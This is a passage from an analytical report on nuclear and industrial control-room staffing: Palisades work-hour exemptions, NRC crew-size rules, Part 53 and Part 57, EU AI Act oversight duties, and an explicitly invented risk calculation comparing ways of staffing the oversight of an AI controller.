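The restart of the Palisades nuclear plant in Michigan has tested how long people can work outage hours. The plant closed in 2022, and its owner, Holtec International, is trying to make it the first decommissioned US nuclear plant to run again. Work-hour limits took effect on 25 August 2025, when the plant regained its authority to operate. Because it went straight into an outage, it could use the looser outage limits for 60 days. It then needed an exemption for each further period.

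| Period | Dates | Control room operators included |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary outage allowance | 25 August to 23 October 2025 | Yes |
| First exemption | 3 November 2025 to 1 January 2026 | Yes |
| Second exemption | 6 January to 6 March 2026 | No |
| Third exemption | 60 days from 13 March to 4 April, depending on the group, later extended to 18 June | No |
| Fourth exemption | 18 June 2026 until nine days before fuel loading | Yes |

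The Federal Register (2025) records the company's request to include operators in the first exemption. During an outage, an operator who takes three days off in every 15 can work twelve 12-hour shifts, an average of 67 hours a week compared with 54 normally. Maintenance staff, with one day off in seven, can work 72 hours a week.

The NRC explained the later exemptions in three notices, issued in January, March and June, all titled *Palisades Energy, LLC; Palisades Nuclear Plant; Exemption* (2026). For the second exemption, it accepted a two-week rest period in which staff worked no more than 48 hours a week, with set dates for some of the longest-working groups to return to normal hours. The company reported that it had made three fatigue assessments because of concerns about individuals, and that none found fatigue to be a factor. This is weak reassurance, because it covers only the people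 someone thought to assess.

The NRC calculated that by March the plant's rules had let staff work up to 72 hours a week on 166 of the previous 195 days. The company offered a third rest period of 21 days at up to 50 hours a week, and extended it to at least four weeks after the NRC judged it insufficient. The company also promised four consecutive days off to the groups at highest risk. It proposed that supervisors watch for fatigue and that workers report their own, but the NRC did not count this plan in its decision because such measures should be routine at any plant. The NRC also noted that people do not report fatigue consistently during outages.

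The NRC allowed the extra hours anyway. The agency reasoned that contractors often choose jobs for the overtime, so normal hours might drive away the skilled people who were restoring safety equipment. A delay would also keep the plant's electricity off the grid. But the agency rejected the company's argument that longer hours would help it manage fatigue.

In June the NRC approved a fourth exemption, again without accepting that argument. It had previously judged the risk as if Palisades were an operating plant in an outage, but now it considered what an error could do while the reactor held no fuel. The spent fuel in the storage pool had been cooling for at least four years, so an accident there would develop slowly and release less radioactive material. The NRC therefore thought a tired worker was unlikely to put the public in immediate danger. But it accepted that tired workers could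 leave hidden defects that would matter once the plant was running.

The plant had to return to normal hours nine days before loading fuel, which matches the rule requiring a 34-hour break in any nine days. That guarantees operators one good rest, whereas the agency had wanted four weeks of shorter hours from other groups in March. Operators had less to recover from because the second and third exemptions did not cover them, but two months at up to 67 hours a week is still a long time before work that raises the risk at the plant.

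Workers began loading fuel in late August, and one fuel assembly tipped by 30 degrees soon afterwards. According to Michigan Public's *Fuel loading to resume at Palisades after workers remove damaged fuel assembly* (2026), Holtec and the NRC were still investigating the cause in October. Under the exemption's terms, the operators should have been back on normal hours by then.

Arnie Gundersen, a critic of the restart who advises the campaign group Don't Waste Michigan, says that nine of 15 licensed operators failed their exam. If only the other six could stand watch, they could fill little more than one post while working normal hours. The National's *Palisades recovers damaged nuclear fuel assembly, but critics of restart escalate concerns* (2026) reports that an NRC inspection found staff in the plant's supply chain and quality assurance departments hesitant to raise safety concerns. Those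 staff are not operators, but the finding shows why a plant cannot depend on workers to say that they are too tired.

### Staff who cannot go home

In a hurricane or an epidemic, a plant may keep some of its staff on site and the rest away. If two of the five people who share a post are on site, each works 84 hours a week, 12 more than the 72-hour limit. With three on site, each works 56 hours, which is still over the 54-hour average limit if it lasts six weeks.

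Plants now use waivers or ask the NRC for an exemption when staff must stay on site because of unavoidable outside conditions, such as severe weather, a public health emergency or the failure of local infrastructure. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements*, proposed in June 2026, would add a standing exception for these cases. Plants could use alternative fatigue controls for up to 60 days, consistent with those the agency authorised during the COVID-19 emergency. A plant that needed longer would have to request an exemption. The NRC says the present rules cover plant emergencies but not this situation, and that waivers and individual requests are more burdensome than a standing exception.

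The same proposal would end plants' annual reports to the NRC on how often they waive the limits. The agency says that waivers have become rarer since 2009, which it takes as a sign that the limits work, and that inspectors could still examine the plants' own records. But the agency knows about the decline from those annual reports. Without them, it could fail to notice that a plant had begun using waivers to staff an extra post until an inspector checked the plant's records.

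Published objections to the proposal have focused on its changes to plant security. The Union of Concerned Scientists said the changes would "dramatically weaken" protection against terrorist attacks, according to The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026).

The NRC has kept its work-hour limits for the first new reactors and may loosen them for others. The eCFR's *General provisions for facilities licensed under 10 CFR part 53* requires plants licensed under the NRC's 2026 rule for advanced designs to apply the same work-hour controls and report their waivers each year. The law firm Pillsbury explains that a separate proposal from May would let some microreactor owners design their own fitness-for-duty programme, for example if the reactor would keep radiation doses after an accident within a set limit without any operator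 action. A tired operator matters less at such a plant, but microreactors may have very small crews, which are the least able to cover for a member who is ill.

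## Rules on how many operators must be present

A plant could comply with limits on working hours with only one operator on duty. Separate rules set how many people must be present. A regulator can set the same numbers for every plant, or let each company work out its own and justify them in a staffing plan, which specifies how many people, with which qualifications, will be on duty in each state of the plant. The United States has used both methods for nuclear plants, so its rules are useful for comparing them.

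### The table of 1983

Before the Three Mile Island accident, federal rules required one licensed person at the controls of a running reactor, according to the NRC's 2026 guidance on staffing plans. A senior operator had to be at the plant or readily available on call, so the person at the controls could legally be the only licensed person on site.

In July 1983 the NRC published a stricter rule, 10 CFR 50.54(m), which sets the minimum number of licensed people on site during each shift. The NRC's 2005 *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests* reprints the rule's table, and the part for sites with one or two reactors is below.

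| Reactors operating | Site with one reactor | Two reactors, one control room | Two reactors, two control rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 senior operator, 1 operator | 1 senior operator, 2 operators | 1 senior operator, 2 operators |
| One | 2 senior operators, 2 operators | 2 senior operators, 3 operators | 2 senior operators, 3 operators |
| Two | Not applicable | 2 senior operators, 3 operators | 3 senior operators, 4 operators |

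A site with one operating reactor needs four licensed people on each shift, or roughly 20 licensed staff in total at about five people per post. A reactor counts as operating unless it is in cold shutdown or refuelling.

While the reactor runs, a senior operator must be in the control room and another licensed person must be at the controls, but the other two of the four may be elsewhere on the site. The NRC explains the numbers as a margin of safety, with enough people to run the plant "plus one more, in case something happens to one of them". The extra person need not watch the same panels as anyone else, so the table requires a standby operator but not a second operator.

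### Four minutes at Shearon Harris

Crews sometimes broke the rule by leaving the control room. NRC's *Control Room Staffing Below Minimum Regulatory Requirements* (1995), the notice that records the brief lapse at Robinson, lists seven such events at six plants between 1992 and 1994.

On 28 November 1994, both reactor operators on shift at the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina left the control room for about four minutes while the reactor was at power. The senior operator stayed with three unlicensed trainee operators, who were assigned to the reactor panel, the balance-of-plant panel and the senior operator's desk, so the positions may well have looked filled. The trainee at the balance-of-plant panel realised that no licensed operator was supervising him, and the senior operator paged one of the reactor operators to come back.

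The longest lapse lasted about 22 minutes, at the Byron plant in Illinois in October 1993. The senior operator in charge of a control room for two reactors, one of them at full power, handed over to a colleague and toured the plant. The colleague, who did not usually work in the control room, then left to look into an equipment problem. The reactor operators did not notice that they had no senior operator until someone called asking for the one who was touring the plant.

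At the Hope Creek nuclear plant in New Jersey in 1992, a supervisor and the shift technical advisor left the control room through different exits, each believing the other was staying. The reactor operators noticed and paged the advisor, who returned within three minutes.

The notice reports no harm from any of these lapses, but they show that a plant can have enough licensed people on site without having the right ones in the control room. Hiring another senior operator would not have prevented the mix-up at Hope Creek, because both people who left were qualified to stay. Plants responded with discipline and training, and some put clips or bands on security cards to remind operators not to leave. A spoken handover, in which the person taking over says so before the other leaves, would deal more directly with the misunderstandings at Hope Creek.

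### Plants without a method

Even a plant that complies with the table may have too few people for an emergency. The table covers only licensed operators, and the NRC warned in 1991 that some plants had also assigned operations staff to the fire brigade or the security response. A fire could then take people away from the reactor when the crew needed them.

NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Shift Staffing* reports that an industry body then asked 113 licence holders about their staffing. All 110 that replied said it was adequate, and nearly all said they had reviewed it after the warning. But when researchers visited seven plants and walked staff through accidents that would stretch a crew, they found that the plants had no systematic process for setting staffing levels, although suitable methods existed. Plants with reactors from the same manufacturer made very different decisions in the exercises,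 so their crews did very different work.

All seven plants had written the legal minimum into their technical specifications, the binding conditions of their licences. They typically staffed shifts above that minimum, but they were also trying to cut operating costs, which can lead plants to staff only to the minimum. Seven plants are a small sample. The NRC decided in the mid-1990s that it lacked the grounds for a general rule, and it closed the issue in 1996 with no new requirements.

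### Asking for a smaller crew

A company that wants fewer people than the table requires has to ask the NRC for an exemption and show that the public would be at least as well protected. The agency wrote its 2005 guidance because new designs and more automation were likely to lead to such requests. According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Regulatory Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests*, earlier research at the Halden project had found that crew size should depend on a plant's design, including its automation, rather than on a prescribed number.

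The review has 11 steps, which were meant for reactors, but the tank from the earlier examples shows how they work. Suppose the tank's owner wants one operator on duty instead of two.

Reviewers first establish what the company wants and what its terms mean. For example, "at the controls" needs a new definition if the operator will carry a portable screen around the site. Reviewers then read the concept of operations, which describes who runs the plant and how. It covers the operator's responsibility for monitoring and overriding the automation, and how control passes between machine and person. For the tank, the company would explain that an automatic controller fills it and that the operator can close the valve by hand.

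Next, the company picks the conditions that would be hardest for the smaller crew and justifies leaving others out. The guidance lists failed instruments, heavy or changing workload, and fatigue. A fair test for the tank would be a valve that sticks open at 4 a.m. while the level gauge gives unreliable readings. The company also has to look for lessons from similar plants and other industries.

Next, the company lists every function that safety depends on and assigns each to a person, a machine or both, to use human strengths and avoid human limitations. It might leave the alarm to a machine and the diagnosis to the operator, and add a protection system that stops the pump at 90%. The protection system would be a much stronger argument for having one operator than better training would be.

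Task analysis breaks each function into tasks and compares the time available with the time required. The guidance calls for a statistical distribution of the time required, because operators can often run out of time even when the average is within the limit. The operator who waits for the tank's alarm needs 19 of the 20 minutes available. If 19 minutes is an average and the times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of two minutes, the tank overflows in about 31% of cases. The analysis also rates the load on the operator's eyes, ears, thinking and hands, and considers whether tasks overlap.

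Reviewers then check that no job combines conflicting duties. One example in the guidance is a senior operator who is supposed to keep an overview of the plant but also has to work controls or answer questions from outside the room. The controller-in-charge at LaGuardia, who was also working ground control during an emergency, was in a similar position. The company sets out its staffing plan only after this check, giving the number of people in each job on each shift and the travel time of anyone who has to come from elsewhere.

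### Testing the crew before approval

The NRC calls validation of the staffing plan the most important step. The company has to show that the proposed crew can do the work, using experience from similar plants, tests with people in a simulator, computer models of human performance or a mix of these. Suggested criteria in the guidance include starting a task within 60 seconds of an event, omitting no actions, and exceeding the nominal time for a task by no more than 10%. A company could meet the 10% criterion and still have almost no margin. The tank operator has seven minutes of work after the alarm, so a run that is 10% slower takes 7.7 minutes and leaves 18 seconds before the tank overflows.

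Reviewers also check that the workload is neither too high nor too low. The lower limit matters for automated plants because an operator with almost nothing to do is more likely to lose track of the process.

Each kind of evidence has weaknesses. Simulators are often busy with training, and a new design may have few or no qualified operators to test. Computer models need estimates where data are missing. Simulator trials also measure rare failures poorly. If a crew completes 30 independent runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing a rate below 1% would take about 300 runs without a failure. A trial can show that a crew of two is plainly too small, but will rarely show whether a crew of three misses one fault in 100 or one in 1,000.

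The long, dull sessions with a late fault suggested earlier would provide the most information about a smaller crew, but they are the most expensive trials to run.

### Part 53 and the staffing plan

The NRC has now made the staffing plan the normal way to set operator numbers for new designs. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the agency released its final Part 53 rule on 25 March 2026, and calls it the first new framework for licensing reactors since 1989. The rule has been in force since the spring and covers any type of reactor. Companies can still choose the older licensing routes, where the 1983 table applies. The NRC's guidance for Part 53 says that the table reflects large water-cooled reactors and could require "too many or too few operators" for other types.

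The eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* divides plants into two classes. A self-reliant-mitigation facility meets five design criteria, which essentially mean it can handle accidents without relying on its operators. Every other plant is an interaction-dependent-mitigation facility.

The eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* contains the staffing rules for both. A plant that depends on its operators must explain why the proposed numbers, positions and qualifications are enough to maintain its safety functions in every mode of operation, and support this with human factors analysis. The NRC reviews these plans with an adapted version of the 2005 guidance, so the steps above still apply.

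A self-reliant plant needs only enough generally licensed reactor operators to monitor its fuelled reactors continually and to make sure that someone is always responsible for the plant. The rule itself grants the general licence, so the NRC does not license each operator individually, but it must approve the plant's programmes for training and examining them. The rule sets no minimum number, so one person on duty could be enough if the plan shows how someone else takes over when that person is ill or needs a break.

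Operators in both classes must be able to start a reactor shutdown immediately from wherever they are. At a self-reliant plant, they must also receive the plant's data, be able to send out operations and maintenance staff promptly, and carry out their part of the emergency plan. The rule therefore allows operators to be away from the reactor, but an operator in another town would depend on a communication link, as Yggdrasil's onshore crew will.

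Part 53 also fills a gap in the 1983 table by requiring each staffing plan to explain how the plant will cover maintenance, radiation protection, the fire brigade, security and emergency response as well as the control room. The plan must also provide for engineering help for the crew.

Some requirements remain fixed. Under the eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, a licensed person must directly supervise any alteration of the reactor core, including fuel loading, and may have no other duties at the time. The only exception is for plants that refuel while running at power. The 1983 rule has a similar requirement, which was in force at Palisades when a fuel assembly tipped there in 2026. A supervisor with no other work is more likely to notice a mistake, but this does not prevent every mishap.

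Once the NRC approves a staffing plan, the plant must follow it until it has permanently shut down and removed its fuel, unless it changes the plan through a formal process. An inspector can therefore check crew numbers against a Part 53 plan as easily as against the 1983 table. The main difference in the standard of proof is that an exemption has to match the safety the table provides, while a Part 53 applicant has no default crew for comparison and must show that its own crew is sufficient. The result under Part 53 therefore depends more on the quality of the company's analysis and the NRC's review.

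The NRC's published guidance also deals mainly with plants that depend on their operators. It does not cover staffing reviews of self-reliant plants, although it says reviewers may adapt parts of it.

### The microreactor proposal

On 1 May 2026 the NRC proposed another set of rules, Part 57, for very small reactors. The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) describes reactors that produce from a few kilowatts to several tens of megawatts, some small enough to be transported in containers. The agency expects customers such as remote communities, military bases and industrial sites.

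National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* explains that the proposal would cover only reactors that contain no more than 10 metric tons of nuclear fuel material and could not expose a person at the site boundary to more than 1 rem of radiation in an accident. For comparison, the three employees who entered the auxiliary building at Three Mile Island each received 0.8 rem.

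NRC's *Proposed Part 57* says that applicants could include features for remote or autonomous operation, and that staffing and qualification requirements would reflect the smaller role of operators. Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator might oversee a fleet of reactors.

Public comments on the proposed Part 57 closed on 15 June. The executive order behind the proposal set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for the final rule. The proposal was apparently still pending in October, when ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* described a different measure as the first major reactor rule change completed under that order. Until Part 57 takes effect, the 1983 table and Part 53 are the relevant staffing rules.

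The NRC is also revising its rules for existing plants. A September 2026 proposal would add flexibility in licensing control room staff, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). The published list of changes does not mention the minimum crew in the 1983 table.

### The argument over smaller crews

Supporters of smaller crews argue that when a reactor cools itself by gravity and natural circulation, a fault may develop slowly enough for the plant to call people in before it becomes dangerous. The 2005 guidance accepts this reasoning, which also applied to the slowly filling tank. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57* argues more broadly that rules for large reactors can be a poor fit for reactors that hold little nuclear material and depend less on their operators.

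Cost is a strong practical reason to require fewer operators at small reactors. At an illustrative $830,000 a year per post, the four posts that the 1983 table requires for one running reactor cost $3.3 million a year. A 1,000-megawatt plant running 90% of the time produces 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year, so the crew costs about 42 cents per megawatt-hour. A 5-megawatt reactor produces only 39,420 megawatt-hours, so the same crew costs $84 per megawatt-hour. If one operator oversaw ten such reactors, the cost would fall to about $2. Under the 1983 table, most microreactors would probably never be built.

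Opponents of smaller crews can point to the spare person in the 1983 table. If the only operator collapses, falls asleep or leaves the room, nobody is left to do the job, and the NRC's list of lapses includes cases of qualified people leaving. Companies also save money when the staffing plans they write call for fewer people. The seven plants in the 1990s study had no method for setting their staffing and were looking for savings, so regulators have reason to test such plans rigorously.

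Overseeing a fleet adds a problem of its own. Suppose that each of ten reactors needs the operator's full attention for one hour in 500. While the operator is dealing with one, the chance that at least one of the other nine also needs attention is

1 − (499 ÷ 500)⁹ ≈ 1.8%

That is low enough for a standby operator to cover if the reactors fail independently, as the calculation assumes. But the proposal encourages companies to build many copies of one design, so a software error or cyberattack could affect all ten reactors and leave the operator with ten emergencies at once.

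The disagreement over smaller crews is mostly about whether a reactor can shut down and cool safely without human action. If it can, an operator's lapse matters little, and a second operator would prevent few accidents. But if that claim depends on a passive cooling system that nobody has tested at full scale, the operator may be needed and have no colleague to help. The case for a smaller crew is therefore good for a reactor that has demonstrated that it can do this.

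The case for a smaller crew is weaker at an existing large plant that adds automation or AI. The software may take over much of the routine work, but the reactor holds as much fuel and heat as before, and someone still has to recognise the rare faults that the software misses. The 2005 guidance lets existing plants apply for exemptions based on new automation, and the simulator trials matter most for these plants.

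### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The US rules above specify who must be present at a reactor, whatever software it uses. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead regulates AI systems, with the heaviest obligations on those it classes as high-risk, wherever people use them.

Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, spot signs of malfunction, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. Under the Act, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias, which it mentions by name. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since a warning barely reduced errors while people were using the AI in the cell-image experiment described earlier.

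Companies that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither duty requires a minimum number of operators. One trained operator who can see the output and press the stop button could satisfy both, even when working alone at night.

The Act requires two people only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd with cameras. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control or asylum where they consider it disproportionate. According to the Act's preamble, it may be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically. Such a log can't prove that the two people judged the match independently.

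The Act's high-risk list includes critical infrastructure, where it covers AI used as a safety component in managing or operating road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The preamble describes these components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. It gives the example of a system that monitors water pressure.

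An AI that warns grid operators of a dangerous overload would probably count as high-risk, and so might one that protects a power station, but a program that only drafts shift reports would not. AI that performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task can also fall outside the high-risk class, so suppliers of advisory tools have an incentive to describe them that way. Air traffic control and chemical plants are not on the list of high-risk uses, although AI in a chemical plant may come under the Act as a safety part of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment.

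The obligations for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments made that year postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of products already covered by EU safety law. A system on the market before the relevant date generally comes under the obligations only if its design later changes significantly. Article 14 therefore does not yet give enforceable protection to an operator who works with an AI safety component in a European grid control room, though national safety rules still apply.

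### What nuclear regulators say about AI

Nuclear regulators have mostly applied their existing rules to AI. Part 53 defines automation as a device or system that partly or fully accomplishes a function or task. This covers AI as well as simple controllers, so a company that assigns a safety function to an AI must say so when it divides the work between people and machines.

The 2005 guidance mentioned "intelligent agents" that could help crews monitor a plant, detect disturbances and plan a response, and that might reduce the number of people needed. The NRC's 2026 guidance for Part 53 keeps that passage unchanged. Reviewers therefore have a procedure for judging a crew that works with AI, but the procedure predates programs that can answer the same question differently each time.

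The NRC's strategic plan for AI, published in 2023, distinguishes four levels of use:

| Level | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Insight | A person, with a machine's assistance |
| Collaboration | A person, with a machine contributing more to the decision |
| Operation | A machine, under a person's supervision |
| Full autonomy | A machine, without human intervention |

The agency expects to scrutinise a system more closely as the machine makes more of the decisions. The advisory programs now in US plants are at the first two levels. Supervisory control by AI would be at the third, and the test on Purdue's research reactor was a step toward it.

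In a joint paper in 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States advised developers to consider together how much harm a failure of the AI could do and how much autonomy the AI has. An AI that ranks maintenance jobs for an engineer is low on both, while one that moves control rods by itself is high. The NRC's own review, described earlier, left open whether operators should keep training on controls that an AI operates.

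Manual practice affects crew size. An operator who has not moved a control by hand for a year may be too slow to take over when the AI fails, and a second operator with the same lack of practice would be little help. A staffing plan for a control room with AI should therefore specify how often each operator takes manual control, in the simulator or on the plant, as well as how many operators are on duty.

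## Calculating whether an extra operator lowers the risk

A company that has to justify its crew in a staffing plan can do so partly by combining the calculations from the earlier sections. In the invented example used here, an AI controller runs a 12-hour start-up at a chemical plant, heating a vessel and feeding in the reactants. If it feeds them too fast and nobody stops it, the vessel explodes.

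### The assumptions

Every number in this table is an assumption, and none describes a real plant.

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Dangerous errors by the AI controller | 1 in 1,000 start-ups |
| Time available to correct one | 30 minutes |
| Errors that one operator misses or corrects too late | 10% |
| Share of those misses in which the operator sees that something is wrong but cannot solve it | Half |
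| Dependence between two operators at the same screens | High |
| Dependence with separate duties and a blind check | Low, but the second operator alone would miss 20% |
| Dependence between the first operator and a standby operator | Moderate |
| Standby operator's takeover | Call at minute 10, arrival at minute 14, fault corrected by minute 24 |
| People in range of an explosion | Two technicians and everyone in the control room, all of whom die |
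| Hours worked | The company hires for any extra post, so weekly hours stay the same |
| Effect of regular breaks | The person watching is one point less tired on a ten-point scale |
| Automatic shutdown | Designed for 80% of the dangerous errors, and fails on 1% of those |
| Cost | $95 per operator-hour, and $1,000 per start-up for shutdown equipment |

The hourly cost follows from the earlier figure of about $830,000 a year for a post filled day and night.

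### Six ways to staff the start-up

The probability of an accident is the controller's error rate, times the chance that the first operator misses the error, times the chance that the backup fails too. Multiplying this probability by the number of people in range gives the expected deaths. The calculation is easiest to follow over a million start-ups, in which the controller makes 1,000 dangerous errors.

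A lone operator misses 100 of the errors. Each explosion kills the operator and two technicians, so the expected deaths are 300.

With high dependence, a second operator who watches the same screens misses 55% of the errors the first one missed. That leaves 55 explosions, but each now kills four people, for a total of 220 deaths.

With separate duties and a blind check, one operator follows the AI's display and the other follows the raw readings, and either may stop the feed. The second operator has the harder job and, working alone, would miss 20% of errors. Low dependence between the operators raises this only to 24%, so there are 24 explosions and 96 deaths.

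A standby operator waits, awake, in a building out of range of an explosion. In 50 of the 100 misses, the first operator notices nothing and never calls, and the resulting explosions kill three people each. In the other 50, the standby operator comes but first hears a mistaken diagnosis, and fails about 23% of the time. This adds about 11.4 explosions, which kill four people each because the standby operator is now in range. The expected deaths are therefore 50 × 3 + 11.4 × 4, or about 196.

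In a relief rotation, two people alternate one-hour turns, and the one resting leaves the danger area. Based on the fatigue effect that Griffiths and colleagues measured in students, being one point less tired would cut the miss rate from 10% to 7.4%, resulting in 74 explosions and 221 deaths.

The automatic shutdown backs up a single operator. It does nothing about the 20% of errors that its designers did not foresee and fails on 1% of the rest, so it lets through 20.8% of the errors the operator misses. That leaves about 21 explosions, with 62 deaths.

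| Option | Accident probability (per million start-ups) | Expected deaths (per million start-ups) | Staff cost per start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator | 100 | 300 | $1,140 |
| Two at the same screens | 55 | 220 | $2,280 |
| Two with separate duties and a blind check | 24 | 96 | $2,280 |
| Standby operator on site | 61 | 196 | $2,280 |
| Relief rotation | 74 | 221 | $2,280 |
| Automatic shutdown with one operator | 21 | 62 | $1,140, plus $1,000 for equipment |

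The ranking of the staffing options depends on whether the company counts explosions or deaths. A second operator at the same screens prevents more explosions than a standby operator, but more people die because the second operator is within range of an explosion for all 12 hours. The relief rotation has a third more explosions than the pair at the same screens, but almost the same number of deaths. If the resting operator also answers calls for help, and the calls don't disrupt their rest, expected deaths fall to about 141 with the same two people.

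Dividing the extra cost by the deaths prevented gives about $4 million per death for the automatic shutdown, $6 million for the blind check, $11 million for the standby operator, and $14 million for both the relief rotation and the pair at the same screens. US government agencies typically value preventing one death at somewhat over $10 million, so the two $14 million options would be hard to justify by the deaths they prevent alone. This calculation leaves out the cost of a wrecked plant, which could change the conclusion.

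The controller's error rate scales every row of the table equally, so it greatly affects whether any option is worth buying but not which one is best. If the AI made a tenth as many dangerous errors and operators stayed equally alert, the blind check would cost $56 million per death prevented.

### When the ranking changes

The result for two operators at the same screens depends almost entirely on the degree of dependence, which nobody has measured for real crews.

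| Dependence at the same screens | Explosions | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10 | 40 |
| Low | 15 | 58 |
| Moderate | 23 | 91 |
| High | 55 | 220 |
| Complete | 100 | 400 |

At moderate dependence, the pair at the same screens does slightly better than the blind check, and at low dependence it beats the automatic shutdown. The blind check is therefore worthwhile only if operators at the same screens would otherwise make many of the same mistakes. Once dependence passes about 0.72, adding the second operator raises the expected deaths above 300, because the second operator then prevents fewer than a quarter of the explosions. With three people already in range, preventing a quarter is the minimum needed to offset the risk of exposing a fourth.

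Social loafing can have the same effect without such extreme dependence. If dependence stays high and each operator at the same screens catches a tenth fewer errors because the other is there, the pair fails to prevent 113 explosions, more than with one operator. If the company covers the second post with overtime and both operators end up one point more tired, the pair allows 76 explosions and 305 deaths, slightly more deaths than with one rested operator. Under the same overtime, the blind check still helps, and there are 160 deaths.

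The time available changes the order of the list more. Suppose one operator misses 40% of errors with ten minutes available and 4% with two hours, and the operator on the raw readings would miss 70% with ten minutes and 8% with two hours. The table gives expected deaths per million start-ups.

| Option | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator | 1,200 | 300 | 120 |
| Two at the same screens | 1,120 | 220 | 83 |
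| Separate duties and a blind check | 1,144 | 96 | 20 |
| Standby operator on site | 1,200 | 196 | 74 |
| Relief rotation | 968 | 221 | 87 |
| Automatic shutdown with one operator | 250 | 62 | 25 |

When there are ten minutes to prevent the explosion, none of the extra people lowers the risk much, and the automatic shutdown lowers it far more. When there are two hours, the blind check lowers it most. The standby operator is useless at ten minutes and can do harm at twenty, because someone who arrives at minute 14 and needs until minute 24 enters the danger area with no chance of preventing the explosion.

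### The British questions and ladders

The arithmetic assumes that the lone operator is at the screens for 12 hours, but the operator will go to the toilet and may go out to look at a pump. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, funded a method that begins with questions about such absences, after seeing chemical companies cut their operating teams. Brabazon and Conlin (2001), in *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations*, designed it to flag a crew that is too small, not to calculate the right number. HSE's *Human factors*, a web page on staffing levels, still calls the report essential guidance for assessing a crew before and after a change.

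The first part of the method tests whether the crew can physically cope. Assessors choose specific accidents, including the worst ones, and define where everyone is when each begins. They work through eight trees of yes-or-no questions, three on detecting the problem in time and five on diagnosing it and recovering. One tree asks whether somebody is always in the control room. If not, the assessors compare the longest time the operator could be away with the shortest time in which a fault could become unrecoverable. They also ask what happens if the operator falls over outside, how an alarm would reach the operator there, and whether there is a backup if the pager fails. The staffing fails the assessment if an alarm would reach nobody.

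The figures for the invented plant leave out the time when the lone operator is away. If that is 36 minutes of the 12 hours, and in the worst case every error that begins in that time goes uncorrected, the explosions rise from 100 to 145. A relief rotation covers those absences, so its benefit is larger than the table shows.

The second part of the method is a set of ladders, each describing practice from poor to best. The report's main text describes eleven, on subjects such as fatigue, teamwork, training and the management of change. A plant finds the rung that matches its own practice, and a line on each ladder separates acceptable from unacceptable. On the bottom rung of the training ladder, new operators learn informally from colleagues. On a higher rung, the plant requires anyone who covers for a control room operator to spend a minimum time in the job each month. That requirement is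 directly relevant to the Washington tower, where the assistant controller had hardly worked her position in the month before the collision.

An operator may see a fault, diagnose it correctly and still wait, because everyone at the plant knows what a shutdown costs or because it seems wise to ask a manager first. The calculation includes these cases in the 10% miss rate without showing them separately. The same pressures would also make a second operator less likely to act, since they know the same costs and have the same manager.

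The developers tried the method at two chemical sites. At one, they asked what a contractor would do after causing a toxic gas leak. The contractor might run to the control room to report it, but the operator there worked alone and was often outside, so the leak could spread while the contractor looked for someone. Contractors had instructions to call site security instead, and two gave the right answer when asked. The site still decided to put a reminder in the control room and add the question to its weekly audits. Control room operators had to answer the questions in the trees themselves, because even people who had done the job a few years earlier felt too out of touch with it.

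A plant that fails an assessment doesn't always need more staff. It can instead move tasks to other people, change a procedure or buy better equipment. When a company plans to reduce a crew, it first assesses the present arrangement, then adjusts the plan until the new arrangement scores at least as well as the present one, and checks again within six months of the change.

There is little evidence for the method. Its developers ran the trials with site staff, covered only a sample of accidents, and judged for themselves that the results were hard to manipulate. Some industry managers at a 2000 seminar doubted that it would identify every unacceptable risk. The method also gives little information about how much safer one acceptable crew is than another, which calculating the risk helps to estimate. The Energy Institute's *Safe Staffing Arrangements* (2004) extended the method to automated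 plant, before any of today's AI controllers were available.

### Two people in the cockpit

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. EASA first responded on 27 March (EASA, 2026), with a temporary recommendation that was never binding. The recommendation, reproduced by Aviation News Online, was that airlines reassess the risks when a pilot leaves the cockpit, and keep two authorised people there at all times or take equivalent measures.

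EASA has since changed its advice twice. In July 2016 it let each airline decide, after a risk assessment, whether to keep two people in the cockpit. AirlineGeeks' *EASA Releases New Advisory On Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* reported that the 2016 advice concentrated on support programmes and psychological screening for pilots. In May 2026 the agency reinstated two people as its preferred approach, for reasons given in EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026). An airline can still do without the second person if it shows its national authority that its alternative is equally safe.

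The reason for the advice also changed. In 2015 the concern was a pilot who meant to crash. The 2026 bulletin says the recommendation now aims to prevent a loss of control if a lone pilot is incapacitated, and it cites four events from the previous fifteen years. In one of them, on a Lufthansa flight in 2024, the co-pilot lost consciousness while the captain was out of the cockpit. Screening for mental illness, the main European response to Germanwings, does little to protect against a pilot fainting.

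The bulletin's only explanation for the 2016 relaxation is that EASA revised its advice after asking airlines and others for feedback. OPSGROUP (2016), an organisation for people who run flights, noted that the cabin crew member should not sit in a pilot's seat. It added that on many aircraft the spare seat is so awkward to unfold that the pilot would return before it was ready.

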